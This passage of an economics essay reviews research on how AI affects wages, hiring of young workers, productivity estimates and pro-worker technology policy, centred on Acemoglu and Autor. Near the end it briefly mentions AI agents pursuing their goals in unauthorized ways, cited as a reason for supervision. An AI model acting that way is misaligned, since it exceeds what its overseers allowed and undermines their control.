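Levy Yeyati, Judzik and Barbiero (2026), in *Practice Makes Perfect*, used a large US household survey to study how actual pay changed after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. They compared the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software developers and lawyers, with the least exposed, such as truck drivers and waiters. Before the release, each extra year of schooling was associated with 7.5 log points more pay in the most exposed occupations. This return then fell by 0.55 log points, or about 7 percent, relative to the least exposed occupations. The return to another year of experience rose by 0.26 log points for people three years into their careers and fell by 0.12 for those 25 years in.

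Their explanation is that AI makes textbook knowledge easy to obtain, which raises the value of judgment that people learn through practice. Later in a career, more of what people know concerns methods that AI is replacing. This explanation fits Autor's emphasis on scarcity, but it does not directly test his model with Thompson, in which everyone who qualifies for an occupation earns the same there.

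The schooling result is also less secure than it looks. The survey doesn't report the exact pay of very high earners, who are mostly in the exposed occupations. When Levy Yeyati and colleagues applied the same pay cap to the whole period, the estimate barely changed, at −0.53. When they used the Census Bureau's substitute values, it shrank to −0.09. They have a good argument for using the cap, since the substitute values give every top earner in a month the same pay and so erase differences due to schooling. But they also mention a 2026 working paper by Absawy that used the same survey and found a rising education premium. The finding for early-career experience is less sensitive to how high earners are treated, but it is much weaker with a different measure of AI exposure.

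They also report, as background, that the share of college-educated workers in the exposed occupations rose by 0.8 percentage points relative to the less exposed ones after ChatGPT's release, continuing an earlier trend. This matters more for Autor's hopes, because if AI were already opening these jobs to people without degrees in any significant number, that share should have started to fall. Three and a half years may be too short for that to happen, especially where licensing rules have not changed.

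Young people are finding it harder to get hired in these jobs. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) studied payroll records for 3.5 to 5 million US workers a month through June 2026. They found no widespread job losses from AI. But among 22- to 25-year-olds, employment fell by about 11 percent in the more exposed occupations after November 2022 and grew by about 10 percent in the less exposed ones. Young people's employment in the more exposed occupations was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed ones. Experienced workers had no comparable gap. The gap came mainly from firms hiring fewer young people, and base pay did not adjust. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them, while employment was flat or rising where people mostly use it to help them do the work themselves.

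Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe these as early indicators, not estimates of what AI caused. The gap shrinks when they account for occupations' education levels, some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and the pattern is stronger in their payroll sample than in national surveys. If firms now hire only the most promising beginners, some of the higher return to early experience in the pay results could also reflect who got hired.

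If AI is the cause, the young workers' situation looks more like that of the accounting clerks than that of the inventory clerks. Automating a profession's junior tasks leaves a job that requires more expertise and has room for fewer people, which narrows access to it. The model would also predict higher pay for those who remain, but the payroll data do not show that so far. The model can't be used to study what happens next, because each worker in it has a fixed level of expertise and nobody starts as a beginner. In a real profession, a shortage of beginners now could keep expert pay high for years while making the work harder for everyone else to enter.

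## Acemoglu's doubts and where he and Autor part

The argument about pay rests on the assumption that AI will reach a large share of expert work. Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who shared the 2024 Nobel memorial prize in economics, doubts that this will happen soon. He also doubts that tools for less skilled workers will narrow pay gaps by themselves, and that companies will choose to build the most helpful ones. But he and Autor have written together for years, and they agree on more than their reputations as skeptic and optimist suggest.

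### A small estimate and its inputs

In *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, circulated in 2024 and published in 2025, Acemoglu estimated how much AI would raise total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labor and capital. He used a version of Hulten's theorem, under which a technology that makes some tasks cheaper raises overall productivity by those tasks' share of GDP multiplied by the average saving.

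His answer was at most 0.66 percent over ten years. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put different numbers into the same formula in 2024 and got ten times as much. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, an online calculator, sets the two side by side:

| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP in tasks AI can affect | 20% | 60% |
| Share of those tasks that are profitable to automate | 23% | 50% |
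| Average saving on labor costs | 27% | 40% |
| Labor's share of value added in those tasks | 53.5% | 57% |
| Productivity gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% |

In Acemoglu's version, firms profitably automate 4.6 percent of the economy (0.20 × 0.23) and cut costs there by an average of 14.4 percent (0.27 × 0.535). Multiplying the two gives a gain of 0.66 percent. He thought even this might be too high, because the early experiments tested tasks that are easy for AI to learn. He expected smaller savings on tasks where the right decision depends on context and success is hard to measure. His 2024 draft allowed for this and put the gain at about 0.53 percent.

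This is a 2024 estimate based on tools from 2023. The 27 percent saving is the average of the gains in two experiments that Autor also cited, on writing (40 percent) and customer support (14 percent). AI can now do more kinds of work and complete longer tasks, so both the 20 percent exposed share and the 27 percent saving look too low. The 23 percent is harder to update because it depends on a firm's cost of fitting AI into its operations. Doubling the exposed share and the saving, with the rest unchanged, would raise the gain to about 2.7 percent.

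The calculator also includes three scenarios by Anton Korinek and colleagues from 2026, with gains of 0.7, 3.1 and 13.4 percent over six years. That range is so wide that the formula is more useful for showing what people disagree about than for forecasting. The formula also counts only savings on tasks. *contra acemoglu on ai*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that this leaves out AI's effect on research and development, which could matter more than everything Acemoglu included. That seems right as a criticism of the estimated total gain, but it is less relevant to Autor's question of who will do which tasks.

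Acemoglu has barely changed his estimate. In June 2026, *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the 'brainless' AI discourse* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported it as roughly 0.55 percent over a decade, with about 5 percent of tasks profitably automated and GDP 1 to 1.5 percent higher. In a July essay, translated into Chinese as *阿西莫格鲁：AI不会迅速取代多数工作，应以员工为中心而非全面自动化* (虎嗅网, 2026), Acemoglu wrote that AI might fully replace less than 5 percent of work in the next ten years. His example of slow adoption is the speech recognition program Dragon NaturallySpeaking, which was 95 percent accurate in 1997. Because of corporate takeovers, poor marketing choices and compatibility problems, consumers got little from it for two decades.

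Acemoglu also wrote that AI's achievements in coding were confined to laboratory conditions, which is out of date. His broader point, that a capable tool can take years to change how firms work, holds up better. Despite his doubts, he described AI in October as "potentially very important and transformative", in posts that the economist Gans (2026) reprinted with his own replies in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI*.

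If Acemoglu is right that AI will change only 5% of tasks in ten years, both mass unemployment and the middle-class gains Autor hopes for are less likely. At that pace, AI would not move many nurses or paralegals into better jobs.

### How helping less skilled workers can widen pay gaps

Acemoglu also argued that AI can make less skilled workers more productive at some tasks and still increase inequality, if it creates no new tasks for them. The reason is that when workers produce more of something, its price tends to fall.

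Suppose an economy needs two kinds of work, one done by less skilled people and one by more skilled people, and a tool lets the less skilled group produce 10 percent more per hour. What happens to their pay depends on how readily buyers use more of one kind of work in place of the other. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). In the standard textbook model, if the less skilled group's productivity grows by a factor g, their pay relative to the other group changes by a factor of

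g^((σ − 1)/σ).

With g = 1.1 and σ = 2, relative pay rises by about 5 percent. With σ = 0.5, which means each kind of work is of limited use without the other, relative pay falls by about 9 percent. A company whose support agents answer calls faster does not get more calls to answer, so it may need fewer agents.

Acemoglu did not expect AI to increase inequality as much as earlier automation had, because it affects demographic groups more evenly. But he found no evidence that it would reduce wage inequality, and he expected capital owners to gain relative to workers.

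This mechanism applies most directly to people who do their existing job faster, as in most of the early experiments. Autor's nurse practitioner instead takes on tasks that physicians used to do, which pay more than her old ones. The price of those tasks may fall as more people do them, but she can still earn more than she did before. Acemoglu's argument therefore does not refute Autor's, but it does mean that a tool which makes low-paid workers better at low-paid work is not enough to rebuild middle-class jobs.

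### The paper they wrote together

Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, define pro-worker technologies as those that make human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do. (Simon Johnson, also at MIT, shared the 2024 prize.) They sort technological change into five kinds:

| Kind of technology | Example | Effect on the value of expertise | Good for workers? |
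|---|---|---|---|
| Labor-augmenting: workers do their existing tasks better | Electric cable stripper replaces a hand tool | Could rise or fall | Ambiguous |
| Capital-augmenting: machines do their existing tasks better | Lighter, faster cable stripper | Could rise or fall | Ambiguous |
| Automation: machines take over workers' tasks | Robot that installs cable | Falls | No |
| New task-creating: people need expertise that did not exist | Fiber optics, ethernet networks | Rises | Yes |
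| Expertise-leveling: less expert workers do others' tasks | Pulse oximeter | Rises for entrants, may fall for incumbents | Ambiguous |

Only new task creation counts as unambiguously good for workers. It creates demand for expertise that almost nobody has yet, so few existing experts lose out, and it raises labor's share of income. Expertise-leveling usually helps some workers and hurts others. With a pulse oximeter, a medical technician can read a patient's blood oxygen in seconds. This once required someone to draw blood, a laboratory technician to analyze it, and a doctor or nurse to interpret the result. The medical technician becomes more useful, but the others lose some of their scarcity value unless they can move on to harder work.

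The paper's main example is a set of three imagined AI tools for aircraft mechanics, whose median pay was $79,000 in 2024 and who need federal certification to work unsupervised. The Automator has cameras and sensors on a hard hat and tells an untrained person what to do at every step. Airlines would stop paying for training they no longer needed, so wages would fall even if airlines hired more people. The Assistant works with a trained mechanic, suggests tests and repairs, and offers practice cases. It creates new work by helping mechanics solve rare problems they could not solve before, but it also lets juniors do what only seniors used to do. The third tool, Liftoff, trains aircraft mechanics to maintain spacecraft. Because there are hardly any spacecraft technicians yet, the newcomers would compete with few existing workers.

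This narrows what Autor argued in 2024. His central hope was that workers with less training could do some of the work of doctors and lawyers. That is mostly expertise-leveling, which a paper he has since co-written puts in the ambiguous category. He had already accepted that some workers would lose. He has not given up his hope, and the same paper recommends letting nurse practitioners and paralegals do more. But wider access to expert work no longer counts, by itself, as a gain for workers as a group.

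In *wtf is pro worker ai*, Gans wrote that he did not know what pro-worker AI was and doubted that anyone could tell from the paper. Some of the paper's examples support him. Acemoglu and his coauthors praise an AI assistant that guides cleaners through their work orders and checks the results, and criticize the app that Amazon uses to manage delivery drivers. Yet they guess that the two use similar technology and differ in the intention behind them. A government that wanted to subsidize one and not the other would have to judge how an employer planned to use the software, which is much harder than judging the software itself.

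### Why firms may prefer automation

Acemoglu and colleagues think several obstacles can keep firms from buying tools that help workers, even if those tools also raise output.

Managers care about how the money is divided as well as how much there is. Workers whose knowledge is essential to a profitable product can often earn rents, meaning pay above what they could get elsewhere. Consider a firm that produces $100 of value, with $60 going to workers and $40 to owners. If an automation system reduces the total to $95 but the workers' part to $45, the owners get $50, so they gain even though the firm is less productive. Research by Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo suggests that firms aim automation at tasks that pay such rents. A tool that makes workers more essential weakens the owners' bargaining position.

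Developers have their own reasons to favor automation. The large AI companies already know how to build and sell automation software, and startups build what those companies might buy. Many people in the field also want to create artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that exceeds people at everything, so they have little interest in tools that need a person. The US tax code adds to this bias by taxing hiring more heavily than buying equipment or software.

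The paper's authors acknowledge that the evidence for this is thin. There is no authoritative estimate of how much AI investment goes into automation, and they call their view an "informal assessment." They also acknowledge a simpler possible explanation, that helpful tools are less common because they are less profitable or don't work well enough yet.

They propose nine policies. The most practical starts with health care and education, where government is already the largest customer. Public insurance pays 43 percent of American health spending, and public money pays 92 percent of the cost of schooling through high school. Medicare and Medicaid could, for example, set payment rates for nurse practitioners who work with AI tools. There is a precedent in electronic health records, which spread from about 10 percent of US hospitals to nearly all of them in less than a decade after Congress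 created incentives and penalties in 2009. The other proposals are to:

- hire AI experts in government
- fund research on tools that work well with people
- run prize competitions
- tax labor and software more equally
- enforce antitrust law
- give workers a say in how firms use AI
- give people legal rights over expertise that companies use to train models
- loosen licensing rules

### Where they still differ

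Autor is more willing than Acemoglu to expect very powerful AI. In their December 2025 essay *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson describe predictable improvements from larger models and more data as a roadmap to "enormously powerful systems." Acemoglu suspects that current models are "a brittle house of cards" that will fail more often as people demand more of them. Progress since 2024 supports Autor and Thompson's view of what AI can do. Acemoglu replies that the gains had still not appeared in the productivity statistics by July 2026, and his estimate depends on whether AI is used profitably, not only on what it can do.

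On pay gaps, Acemoglu and Autor differ mainly in how much weight they put on expertise-leveling. Ride-hailing apps are a useful test because they removed the need to know a city's streets. The joint paper counts about 289,000 taxi drivers and chauffeurs in the United States in 2000 and 780,000 in 2018. (It gives the increase as around 60 percent, which does not match those counts.) Average earnings in the occupation fell from 67 to 55 percent of the national average. Many people got work they preferred to their alternatives, but the drivers who faced new competition had already been earning less than average. Leveling is more likely to narrow pay gaps when it opens occupations at the top of the pay scale, as Autor wants. The simulation that found a fall in inequality from simplified tasks supports this, but it assumes that AI simplifies those tasks.

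Acemoglu and Autor agree most about incentives, and both have signed the statement that the market will build too few helpful tools. Acemoglu emphasizes corporate power more. He told Lichtenberg that people should be talking about monopoly and the "displacement and unequalizing roles of AI." Autor is more confident that institutions will adapt. If AI removes beginners' jobs, he and Thompson expect apprenticeships, simulators and other training to replace the lost experience, provided that expert workers remain valuable enough to justify the cost. Government can spread a technology quickly when it pays for it, as it did with health records, but changing who may use a technology is hard, as doctors' long resistance to nurse practitioners shows.

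### Whether AI will still need the worker

In their 2024 arguments, Acemoglu and Autor both assumed that AI would leave plenty of expert work to people. One objection is that a system good enough to guide a nurse through a diagnosis, or a paralegal through a contract, may soon be good enough to do it alone. Autor and Thompson take this objection seriously. In chess and Go, teams of humans and machines briefly played better than either did alone, until the machines improved so much that the humans had nothing to add. They think something similar may be happening in customer service.

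Autor's main reply is that tools extend expertise. In the joint paper, this becomes an argument about reliability. An automated system has to be right almost every time because nobody is there to catch its errors, but a tool such as a stethoscope or a laser level can be useful without being infallible. This explains why people should stay involved while AI makes frequent mistakes, but the argument is much weaker once AI makes fewer mistakes than the person checking it. Autor's 2024 premise that AI could not be trusted with facts and numbers has become much weaker as models have improved. By October 2026, Acemoglu's concern about reliability was AI agents pursuing their goals in unauthorized ways. That is a good reason to supervise the agents, though the supervisors would not have to be nurses or paralegals.

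Autor and Thompson also suggest that a partnership between people and AI is likely to last when AI improves slowly, often because there is little money in improving it or because matching human performance costs too much. This test is helpful, but it counts against lasting partnerships in medicine and law, where experts are expensive and companies therefore have a strong reason to automate their work completely.

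Early evidence on software engineers also raises doubts about the partnership view. Autor and Thompson wrote that AI was taking over the expert part of junior engineers' jobs, so entry-level pay should fall while employment might rise as less technical people entered. Payroll data on young workers in AI-exposed occupations instead show lower employment and no adjustment in base pay. There could be other causes, but the pattern is consistent with employers giving junior work to AI rather than to less expert people.

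Another reply is that physical work in unpredictable places is hard to automate. In 2024 Autor pointed to self-driving cars, which had repeatedly missed their promoters' deadlines. By February 2026, though, he and his coauthors were writing that driverless services such as Waymo and Zoox were spreading across American cities and could put ride-hailing drivers out of work. Electricians and nurses do many more kinds of physical task than drivers, and the success of driverless cars doesn't mean robots will soon rewire old houses. But it's no longer safe to assume that slow progress in robotics will always protect these jobs from automation.

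Finally, Autor replies that new work will appear, as it has before. He and Thompson reject what they call the "lump of expertise fallacy," the idea that people have only so much new expertise to master. Past experience supports them, but it comes from periods when machines could not learn judgment. A machine that learns from examples might also learn the new work soon after people invent it.

### Two possible futures

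Autor and Thompson are highly confident that most adults in 2030 will work in jobs much like today's, but they are less sure about 2040 and 2050. They describe two scenarios.

In the more hopeful scenario, AI creates kinds of work that nobody can now imagine, just as few people in 1900 foresaw software engineers. The difficulty is moving people from old work to new. In the other scenario, machines do everything better and more cheaply, and human labor loses its scarcity value. Beachfront property and social status would still be scarce, but most people would have nothing to sell. Labor now receives about 60 percent of the value that industrialized economies produce, so societies would have to find another way to distribute income. People would also lose a source of purpose. Autor and Thompson fear that democracy might not survive if voters came to see most of their fellow citizens as claimants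 who contributed nothing. They add that a steep fall in labor's share of income could cause a political crisis well before human work disappeared.

For this possibility they propose universal basic capital, which would give everyone a meaningful ownership stake in productive assets from birth. Spreading ownership this way would take decades, so they want experiments to begin now. In the joint paper, Autor and his coauthors call AGI distant but say they cannot definitively rule it out. They argue that it would be foolish to abandon helpful tools and training on the assumption that AGI will soon make them pointless. This is a good argument for preparing for several futures, but it does not make the hopeful one more likely.

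In October 2026, Autor told Lichtenberg that he was not mainly worried about a net loss of jobs. He repeated his 2024 warning that people whose specialties disappear will seldom get the new roles. His best-known research supports that concern. He, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson found that wages and workforce participation stayed depressed for at least a decade in the American areas most exposed to Chinese imports. He does not expect AI to repeat that shock, because Chinese competition hurt the US firms exposed to it, while AI can make firms more productive. Displaced workers may still see little of that gain.

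For these workers, he and Thompson recommend wage insurance, which pays part of the difference when someone loses a job and takes a lower-paid one. A US program for workers displaced by trade covered half the gap, up to a limit. Eligible workers returned to employment about three months sooner and earned roughly $18,000 more over four years, not counting the insurance payments. The program paid for itself, but it did not appear to help workers return to better jobs any faster than comparable workers without it.
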